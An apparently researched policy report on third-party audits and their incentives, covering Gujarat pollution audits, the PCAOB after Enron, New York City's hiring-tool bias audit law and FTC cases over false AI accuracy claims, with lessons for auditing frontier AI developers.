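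Every plant under the new rules got random assignment, the central pool, back-checks and pay for accuracy together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Two non-experimental comparisons give hints about pay for accuracy and back-checks. Reported pollution under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as pay for accuracy began, with no such jump under the old rules. More tentatively, auditors who had recently had a back-check at a plant under the old rules reported more accurately at such plants afterwards.

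Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the package depends on the others. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep a higher fee or pass some of it back to the plant. Auditors could also still win business by being known for leniency if they were not randomly assigned. The argument is plausible, and it means that a government that copies only the cheapest part of the package has no evidence that this part will work alone.

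The new rules did not get more plants to file audits. Around 30% of plants in each group submitted none in a typical year, and the dirtiest plants under the old rules seem to have been especially likely not to submit one. Two years may also have been too short for the colleges and auditors to start colluding. Still, a rough calculation put the benefits at $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, and Gujarat made the reforms law in January 2015, according to EPIC.

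### Twice the inspections for a small gain

During the same period, the four economists tested whether more frequent inspections would get similar results. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that they doubled the inspection rate at a randomly chosen half of 960 plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

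Few inspections had costly consequences for the plant. The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* (2018) divides the regulator's dealings with each plant into rounds that start with an inspection, and reports that the regulator dropped the matter in about 83% of them. In the year before the trial, the regulator had issued fewer than eight closure orders per 100 plants. The officials who decided on sanctions did not know which inspections belonged to the trial, so they had no reason to treat the extra ones more leniently.

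Duflo and colleagues blame the weak result mainly on targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it visited half of them less than once a year and the ones it expected to be dirtiest up to ten times. The random visits found fewer extreme violators, the plants likely to face harsh sanctions. In simulations based on the trial, visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits.

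Suppose a plant slightly over the limit has a 5% chance of a severe sanction after each visit. A second visit in the same year raises its risk from 5% to about 10%, which may not justify buying a filter. For a plant that faces a 70% chance each time, the second visit raises the risk to 91%. More inspections are therefore a poor substitute for sanctions at plants that are rarely sanctioned. But the trial did not vary the sanctions, so it does not show that tougher ones would have made the random visits effective.

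The result also qualifies the earlier case for binding a regulator to inspect. A legal duty prevents it from slacking, but a duty to inspect at random also stops it from using what it knows about who is likely to offend. Gujarat's regulator knew little about this, and the researchers conclude that better monitoring would cut emissions. Honest audits could supply that monitoring. The two trials overlapped, and 117 plants got both the new audit rules and the extra inspections. But the audit study left plants with extra inspections out of its emissions analysis, so its estimate doesn't show whether the two measures would have reinforced each other.

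### How Enron's auditor failed

American companies that sell shares to the public also choose and pay the auditors who check their accounts. In November 2001 Enron, an energy trading company, admitted that it had overstated its profits since 1997 by almost $600 million, largely by using partnerships to keep debts and losses off its books. It filed for bankruptcy a month later. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts throughout that period.

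Some people at Andersen saw problems at Enron, but the firm failed to report them. Carl Bass, a member of the internal group that ruled on difficult accounting questions, objected to several of Enron's transactions. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

Enron paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. The fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived losing Enron, but the partners who ran the account in Houston had far more at stake.

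Until then, the penalties had been modest. In June 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, fined Andersen $7 million over its audits of Waste Management, another client that had inflated its profits. Enron alone paid Andersen that much in less than two months. Other auditors didn't provide much of a check either. Large accounting firms reviewed each other's quality controls, and Deloitte found Andersen's adequate in a review released a month after Enron's bankruptcy.

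The next penalty destroyed the firm. In June 2002, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff had shredded Enron documents, and the firm gave up auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. Only four accounting firms of that size were left, which gives regulators a reason to hesitate before threatening any of them with a similar penalty.

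### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which strengthened both audits and the penalties for false claims. Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify their company's accounts, and they face up to 20 years in prison if they wilfully certify false ones. The Act moved the power to hire and pay the auditor from management to a committee of independent directors. It also barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and required the partner in charge to step aside after five years.

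Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, companies still pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change audit firms regularly, but the Act did not require this. In 2013 they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

Congress instead put a supervisor over the auditors. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private non-profit overseen by the SEC, registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects firms and disciplines offenders (Newsfile, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*, 2026). It inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year, and the rest at least every three years. Inspectors pick a sample of completed audits, mostly those that look risky, then read the files and question the staff to judge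 whether the auditor gathered enough evidence for its opinion. A deficient audit does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong.

The public inspection report describes deficient audits without naming the clients. The PCAOB keeps any criticism of a firm's wider quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. It can also fine auditors, bar individuals and revoke a firm's registration. In 2024 it imposed its largest fine, $25 million, on KPMG's Dutch firm after hundreds of staff had cheated on training exams.

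Like Gujarat's back-checks, these inspections work best when the auditor doesn't know which audits the inspectors will choose. KPMG's American firm obtained confidential lists of planned inspections through former PCAOB employees, and its staff reviewed the files of the listed audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle the case, which also covered exam cheating.

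### Whether the inspections improve audits

Researchers have no back-checks for company accounts, so they rely on indirect signs of quality. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Phillip Lamoreaux, 2016) compares foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not, because foreign governments kept its inspectors out. Companies whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect received more warnings that they might fail and more reports of weak internal controls, and showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. But the countries that refused access may differ in other ways, and more warnings are an improvement only if the warnings were justified.

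Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used differences in when auditors' inspections began to study the effect of inspection. Share prices responded more strongly to surprising profit figures after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market for public companies after the Act, and that they had generally done poorer work than those who stayed. The three studies reach similar conclusions, but none measures how many false accounts the inspections prevented.

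PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They mostly pick risky audits, so these rates overstate how common poor audits are. In August 2026 the PCAOB reported better results at the six largest firms (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). Inspectors may have found fewer deficiencies because audits improved or because they looked less hard.

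### A supervisor under pressure

The second possibility matters because the PCAOB's leadership and priorities are changing. In January 2026 the SEC appointed Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at the accounting firm EY, as the PCAOB's new chairman, along with three new board members. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, promised "sensible, efficient oversight". The SEC had already cut the PCAOB's budget for the year by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026). Most of the money comes from a levy on public companies and brokers, which Atkins likened to a tax.

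Atkins's main concern is that the PCAOB may burden businesses too heavily. Others complain that the PCAOB is slow. The law requires it to keep its investigations secret until it settles or decides a case, and the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, says that accounting firms drag cases out to delay publicity for years. The SEC can publicise its cases earlier. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) reports that the SEC is building its own group to pursue auditors, and describes this as a sign that the SEC may take over the PCAOB's role as the main enforcer.

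The PCAOB also delayed QC 1000, its new quality-control standard for firms, and planned to ask the public which of the standard's requirements it could drop, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026). In June, Logothetis set out plans to overhaul inspections, as Cohn reported in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* (2026). In August, the PCAOB was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026). The overhaul was still under way in October, when the PCAOB revised its agenda for new standards and rules after consulting the public on it for the first time, as Hagy reported in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (2026).

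### An auditor of AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want governments to set up a similar non-profit for AI, an "auditor of auditors". The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could revoke the accreditation of auditors who did poor work. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties to developers, standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period before staff move between auditors and developers. They don't choose a payment model but call for urgent work on alternatives to having developers pay their auditors.

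| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | Almost nobody |
| Gujarat, trial rules | A random draw | A central pool, at a flat rate and later by accuracy | Engineering colleges, which re-measure 20% of readings |
| US companies before 2002 | Usually management | The company | Other accounting firms |
| US companies since 2002 | Independent directors | The company | The PCAOB, which inspects a sample of audits |
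| AI, as Brundage and colleagues propose | The developer, on standard terms | Open, with alternatives to the developer under study | A non-profit modelled on the PCAOB |

A PCAOB inspector can compare an audit file with a written auditing standard, and the auditor can compare the accounts with written accounting rules. The colleges in Gujarat had an even simpler job, because the law set a numerical limit and they used the same measuring procedures as the auditors. The Gujarat method would suit some AI claims. If an auditor confirms a 99% refusal rate, a back-checker could rerun a random fifth of the requests on the same version of the model, and the auditor's pay could depend on how closely the results matched. But no comparable measurement can show whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for release. Until there is a standard for that judgement, a supervisor can check only that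 the auditor followed its procedure and kept good records. Brundage and colleagues themselves warn that AI auditing could become a checkbox exercise.

Because there are few frontier developers, an AI auditor could depend heavily on each client. Andersen gave way to a client that supplied less than 1% of its revenue, while an AI auditor with four clients of equal size would lose a quarter of its income if one left. Random assignment would weaken the developer's hold, but few firms have the skills to audit AI, and the Gujarat trial drew on more than 30 audit firms. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business, as it probably does with AI developers. A levy on developers, like the one that funds the PCAOB, could pay the auditors directly.

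A supervisor would also find it harder to publish its findings and punish auditors in such a small market. The PCAOB can keep clients anonymous in its reports because a large audit firm has hundreds of them, but readers could easily guess which of four AI developers a report described. And revoking an auditor's accreditation is a weak threat if developers have nobody else to hire for a legally required audit.

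Financial auditors examine accounts for a year that has already ended, and the PCAOB's reports on these audits often appear more than a year later. By then an AI developer may have replaced the audited model several times. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They also propose new reviews after major releases or serious incidents, with automated monitoring in between. The supervisor would have to check auditors' work just as quickly, on a schedule closer to the ten days Gujarat's colleges typically took to return to a plant than to the PCAOB's.

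## New York City's hiring-tool audits

Like Gujarat's old pollution rules, New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly audit and lets the audited company choose and pay the auditor. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for race and sex bias within the past year. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the world's first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

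### What employers have to do

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to score or classify people, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define "substantially" narrowly, so the law covers an employer only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. The law covers screening as well as the final decision. It does not cover software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied for a job, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the official guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.

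An auditor is not independent if it works for the employer or the software vendor, helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or has a significant financial interest in either company. Being paid for the audit does not disqualify an auditor. The department does not keep a list of approved auditors, and the law includes none of the remedies tried in Gujarat, such as assigning auditors at random.

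The employer must publish a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the results for each group and the date it began using the tool. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues point out that the text leaves unclear whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. If a missing audit counts as a single violation, the fines for a full year without an audit total at most $547,500.

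### The impact ratio

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is the share of a group's applicants that the tool selects (its selection rate) divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30 of 100 applicants in one group and 50 of 100 in the group selected most often, the first group's impact ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

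US federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The first group in the example would need 40 selections to reach 0.8. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the city can fine an employer under it for a missing audit but not for a bad result. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 has to publish it and may then keep using the tool, although the department warns that other laws against discrimination still apply.

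The ratio can also be less reliable than it looks, because many applicants don't state their race or sex and auditors leave them out. Suppose the example had 20 more applicants who didn't give this information. If all 20 belonged to the first group and the tool rejected them all, that group's rate would be 30 of 120 and its ratio 0.5. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be 0.83. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) did this calculation for the audits they could find that disclosed the number of missing applicants. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed the same mix of groups as among the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

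*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on the evidence auditors need, says the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor may also use invented "test data" if there are too few real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit that drew applicants' scores from a random number generator, so it couldn't show how the tool treats applicants. Other audits pooled data from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the company that posted the audit.

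### Why a missing audit proves little

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audits and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The sample over-represented employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results are less informative about shops or warehouses.

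It would be natural to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. Wright and colleagues argue that nobody can know this from outside, and call the situation "null compliance", in which an observer who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. They list seven possible explanations, and the law treats them differently:

| Why the students may have found nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
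|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses one and has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
| It had an audit done and is withholding the results | Yes, if it still uses the tool |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice goes |
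| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, since the law demands a conspicuous place |

The third explanation causes the most trouble. Suppose two employers buy the same program to help decide whom to interview. One gives the program's score 40% of the weight, with 30% each for experience and references. The other gives the score 30% and experience 40%. Only the first needs an audit, but applicants to both see the same online form, and no outsider can see the weights. The law offers no formal way to challenge an employer's judgment about whether it needs an audit.

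Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many of the 391 employers use covered tools. Eighteen audits would mean 30% compliance if 60 employers used such tools, but 6% if 300 did. The 18 audits may not all count as compliance, because some companies publish audits they may not need. One posted its results under a disclaimer saying that the law did not apply to its tool.

Consumer Reports, a consumer group, emailed the employers for the researchers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City, which suggests the law changed some behaviour without producing an audit.

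Gujarat's regulator had an easier task, because it knew which plants owed a report.

### The incentive to hide a bad result

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues gathered 116 audits up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. The two findings are compatible because a report typically contains dozens of ratios, and an audit counts toward the 53% if even one of them is below 0.8. Still, the published results look better than what auditors described in interviews for a companion study. Some auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

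Becker's condition explains why a company might withhold an audit. Suppose publishing a ratio of 0.6 would cost an employer $200,000 on average in discrimination claims. The maximum fine for not publishing for a year is $547,500, so withholding the audit saves money on average unless the chance of a fine exceeds about 37%. Published audits would then come disproportionately from companies with good results, making hiring tools look fairer than they are. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that this happened, but their data are consistent with it.

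### What the Comptroller found

In December 2025 New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits state and local government, published a review of how the city enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The department mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), from the compliance blog RiskTemplate. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline posing as complainants, only three of 12 calls reached the right place. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The department's guide asks people to give the tool's name and type and explain the suspected violation. But an applicant whose employer has illegally given no notice may not know that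 software was involved.

The Comptroller's staff then checked the department's review of 32 companies whose published audits researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had already located. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Both write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells these audits and gains from stricter enforcement. If all 17 violations were real and included the one the department found, the department caught about 6% of the violations at companies it had examined. It was presumably even less likely to catch a company that had posted nothing.

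The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Having only two complaints is weak evidence for that, given how hard it was to make a complaint. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. These included better tracking of complaints, checks on whether companies renew their audits each year, and more use of interviews and software demonstrations. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 cases.

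Sources disagree about whether the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection could have done more. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that it may do so but rarely does. The Comptroller's reading seems stronger, since the department blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. In testimony to the City Council, the department described its policy as an "education-first approach".

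### What has changed in 2026

Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner at the start of 2026 and has taken a much more aggressive approach. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026), the mayor plans to add 71 posts to a staff of 450, and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help build cases. In September the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over the city's delivery-worker laws, not Local Law 144.

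Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026) reports that three city agencies have issued a joint statement on how they will enforce existing law against AI. It also describes the proposed POWER Act, which would let workers and nonprofits sue over a broad range of unlawful business practices. Local Law 144 gives applicants no such right, so the Act could matter a great deal if its final wording covers missing audits. A separate Council bill from May would respond to gaps in enforcing the hiring law by creating an AI office inside the department to handle complaints, according to Hoodline (2026).

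The legal risk of publishing a low ratio has also shifted. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, which challenge practices that harm one group more than another and don't require proof of intent. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that New York State expressly added such claims to its human rights law in December 2025. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 now faces less risk from federal enforcement and possibly more from state claims. State claims give it more reason to fix the tool, but also more reason to hide the audit as long as the city is unlikely to notice.

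### Weak enforcement or narrow scope

The law may have achieved little because nobody enforced it, but it may also cover too few employers for enforcement to matter much. Industry lobbying helped shape the definition of a covered tool, according to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite, and most employers that answered Consumer Reports said they fell outside it. If they were right, even a regulator with unlimited staff would have found few missing audits, because few employers were required to have one.

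Weak enforcement is a better explanation than narrow scope for the poor quality of the published audits, though narrow scope probably accounts for a large share of the missing audits. The companies in the Comptroller's 17 cases had all published audits, and most presumably accepted that the law applied to them, so narrow scope can't explain those cases. It also can't explain why Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date of first use, which employers must disclose, in 86% of the audits they analysed. Department staff could have spotted these omissions by reading the web pages.

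The two problems also reinforce each other. An employer that is unsure whether its tool is covered has little reason to conclude that it is if nobody will check. The city could separate the two effects by randomly selecting employers without audits and requiring them to show how they weigh the software's scores. Neither the department nor the Comptroller appears to have done this.

More staff won't help where the law doesn't cover an employer. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and would have employers file audits in a common public repository. The city could also require every large employer to state whether it uses such a tool and, if so, why it needs no audit. The department could then easily spot employers that filed no statement, and would have a specific claim to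 disprove when a statement was false.

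## US penalties for false claims about AI products

No law requires most US companies that sell AI to hire an auditor, but a company can still break the law by making a false claim about its product. The main federal enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in most industries.

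### Deception and the duty to hold evidence

Under a 1983 FTC policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove the company meant to mislead anyone, so a developer that misread its own data in good faith can still make a deceptive claim.

A company must also have evidence for a factual claim before making it, a duty known as substantiation. If an advertisement says that independent tests prove something, the company must have those tests. Otherwise, the amount of evidence required depends on factors such as the cost of producing it and the harm a false claim could do, so safety claims usually need more evidence than claims about convenience.

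Developers' duty to substantiate their advertising claims makes it less of a problem that they hold the evidence. If a developer advertises a 99% refusal rate, the FTC can demand its tests and does not have to prove that the true rate is lower. If there are no tests, the claim is unlawful even if it is true. The evidence may still be incomplete, because a developer can hand over only its best test run. The duty also rarely applies to vague boasts, known as puffery, because the law assumes that reasonable customers don't rely on them.

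### Four claims about accuracy

Evolv Technologies makes scanners that schools and stadiums use instead of metal detectors. According to the FTC, Evolv advertised that the scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70%. In October 2022 a scanner missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student at a school. Officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. In a 2021 test at a soccer stadium in Ohio, the scanners missed two small handguns and caught knives only 58% of the time, according to Sports Litigation Alert's *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies*.

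Evolv also told customers that a "fully independent third party" had validated its product. The FTC alleged that Evolv had helped the testers, a university centre for sports security, design the experiment, had worked with them to remove negative findings from the report, and had sponsored lunches at their conferences (*Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2024). According to NBC Chicago, Evolv released a 25-page version of the 52-page report. No audit law applied to this test, so the ban on deception was the main legal check on Evolv's claims about the testers' independence.

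Evolv settled with the FTC in November 2024 without admitting or denying the allegations. The order attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) bars it from making claims about accuracy, false alarms or test results unless it already holds competent and reliable evidence. Qualified people must have gathered that evidence objectively, using methods that their profession accepts as accurate. The order doesn't require an outside auditor. Some schools could cancel their contracts and stop paying, but none got a refund. Schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying could not cancel, presumably because they had already seen how the scanners performed.

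IntelliVision sold face recognition software, claiming it had zero gender or racial bias and one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for either claim. Test results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, undermined the claims, according to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*. IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people. Bloomberg Government's *FTC Order Prohibits Facial Recognition Tech’s Unbacked Claims* (2024) reports that the company may claim a lack of bias only if it has competent and reliable testing. The order lasts 20 years, according to Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies*.

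Workado sold a tool for telling whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and claimed it was more than 98% accurate on the output of programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The FTC cited independent testing that put the accuracy at 53% on general-purpose content, barely better than chance if half the texts are human-written. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) gives a likely reason: Workado had trained the tool only on academic abstracts and ChatGPT's output, although it advertised training on material such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Under the final order of August 2025, Workado may not advertise the tool's accuracy without competent and reliable evidence, according to the FTC.

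Texas brought the fourth case under its own consumer protection law. Pieces Technologies sells AI that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. It claimed a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit, according to *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* (Fierce Healthcare). A hallucination is a false or misleading output. In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced that his investigation had found the figures "likely inaccurate", but he gave no rate of his own. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, according to Healthcare Dive. It also complained that Paxton's press release misrepresented the settlement, according to *Company resolves AI ad dispute with Texas AG* (Becker's Hospital Review).

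Pieces paid nothing under its settlement with Texas, according to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024). It agreed either to explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure in its marketing, or to hire an independent auditor and keep its advertising in line with the auditor's findings.

The four claims differ greatly in how easily an outsider could test them. A customer with 20 texts could have shown that Workado's figure was false. A tool that is 53% accurate would make about nine mistakes on 20 texts, while one that is 98% accurate would make five or more only about once in 26,000 tries. A checker would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to confirm Pieces's figure at the 95% confidence level. Disproving the figure could take far fewer summaries if the true error rate were much higher, but the checker would still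 need the patient records behind them. Claims about frontier AI safety often resemble Pieces's claim, because they concern rare failures and much of the evidence is confidential.

### What a first false claim costs

Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado paid no money either. The FTC Act generally does not allow a fine for a first deception. The FTC can seek a fine when a company violates an existing order, knowingly breaks a specific FTC rule, or knowingly does something that the FTC has already ruled unlawful in a contested case.

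For years the FTC got around this limit by asking courts to award money under Section 13(b) of the Act. In 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) allows only injunctions against present or future violations, as Ferguson explains. Ferguson thought letting schools cancel their Evolv contracts was at the very edge of the FTC's authority. Another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, thought this remedy went too far because it rewrote existing contracts.

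The FTC can still obtain refunds, though more slowly, by winning a case before its own administrative judges and then persuading a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Companies can also agree to pay in a settlement. In 2026 Cox Media Group and two partners agreed to pay $930,000 over an advertising service called "Active Listening". The companies had said the service's AI targeted advertisements using conversations picked up by smart devices, but they were reselling email lists, according to National Law Review's *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay* (2026). The money goes to Cox's customers, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final in August.

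Specific rules give the FTC more power. It accused Air AI of breaking two of them by making false promises about earnings and refunds. National Law Review's *Company Banned from Marketing Business Opportunities to Settle FTC Charges* (2026) reports that the FTC obtained an $18 million judgment but suspended all but $50,000 because the operators could not pay. The FTC has had more success with a 2024 rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026) reports 14 completed actions and more than $80 million for consumers. No equivalent rule covers AI safety claims.

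The SEC, which regulates financial markets, can fine a company for a first offence. In March 2024 it brought its first cases over "AI washing", or exaggerating how a business uses AI. Delphia, an investment adviser, had claimed that its AI used clients' personal data to choose investments. Delphia admitted to SEC examiners in 2021 that it had never done this, but kept making the claim. Another adviser, Global Predictions, had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. The fines were small, but Delphia's case shows the value of inspections. SEC staff can examine an adviser's records without waiting for a customer to complain, whereas the FTC does not routinely inspect AI companies.

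| Company | Legal basis | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Evolv, IntelliVision and Workado | FTC Act, first offence | None |
| Pieces | Texas consumer law, first offence | None |
| Cox Media Group and two partners | FTC Act, first offence | $930,000 |
| Air AI | FTC Act and two FTC rules | $18 million judgment, $50,000 to pay |
| Delphia | Securities law, first offence | $225,000 |
| Global Predictions | Securities law, first offence | $175,000 |
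| Facebook in 2019 | Mainly violations of an earlier FTC order | $5 billion |

A first case with no fine or refund deters only companies that fear losing customers or paying legal costs. The threat is greater once a company is under an FTC order, because each violation of the order can bring a penalty of up to $53,088. Texas law does allow fines for a first offence, so the state could have sought one from Pieces.

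The FTC could increase the penalties for first offences without a new law. In 2023 it sent about 670 companies, mostly sellers of health products, a formal notice that unsupported product claims are unlawful. A company that makes such claims after receiving the notice risks a fine. The FTC could send the same notice to AI developers, although a court might not accept that old cases about other products apply to claims about a model's refusal rate.

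### The FTC's approach since 2025

Ferguson became the FTC's chairman in January 2025. That July, in its AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December, the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a writing service that customers could use to generate product reviews.

The original complaint accused Rytr of giving customers the means to deceive others, not of lying about its product. It based this partly on the fact that some customers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* said the complaint did not allege that anyone had published the reviews, or that Rytr knew customers were using them to deceive people. It also said the tool had legitimate uses, such as drafting a genuine review. But the commission said it would continue to act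 against companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a "dual approach" in which the FTC brings fewer cases about what AI products can do but continues to bring cases about false statements. The record so far supports this. All five commissioners voted to bring the Evolv case under the previous administration, and the Workado and Cox cases followed under Ferguson. The change makes specific promises relatively riskier for developers, which gives them more reason to make vague ones.

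In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI. Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* explains that an inaccurate answer would not by itself break the law, but a company could be liable for misrepresenting its system's error rate. The statement would confirm that the ordinary deception test applies to published error rates. The more contentious part concerns companies that steer answers towards a goal they have not clearly disclosed. According to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*, the FTC has no test for distinguishing deliberate steering from an honest mistake. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government would become an arbiter of truth. The FTC had not finalised the statement by early September.

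The FTC has also begun investigating frontier developers. On 30 September it confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but did not say whether it had found any violations (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026). Two weeks later it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The subpoenas cover documents on security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials (Engadget, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Investigators could use these documents to compare what the companies told customers with what the companies knew.

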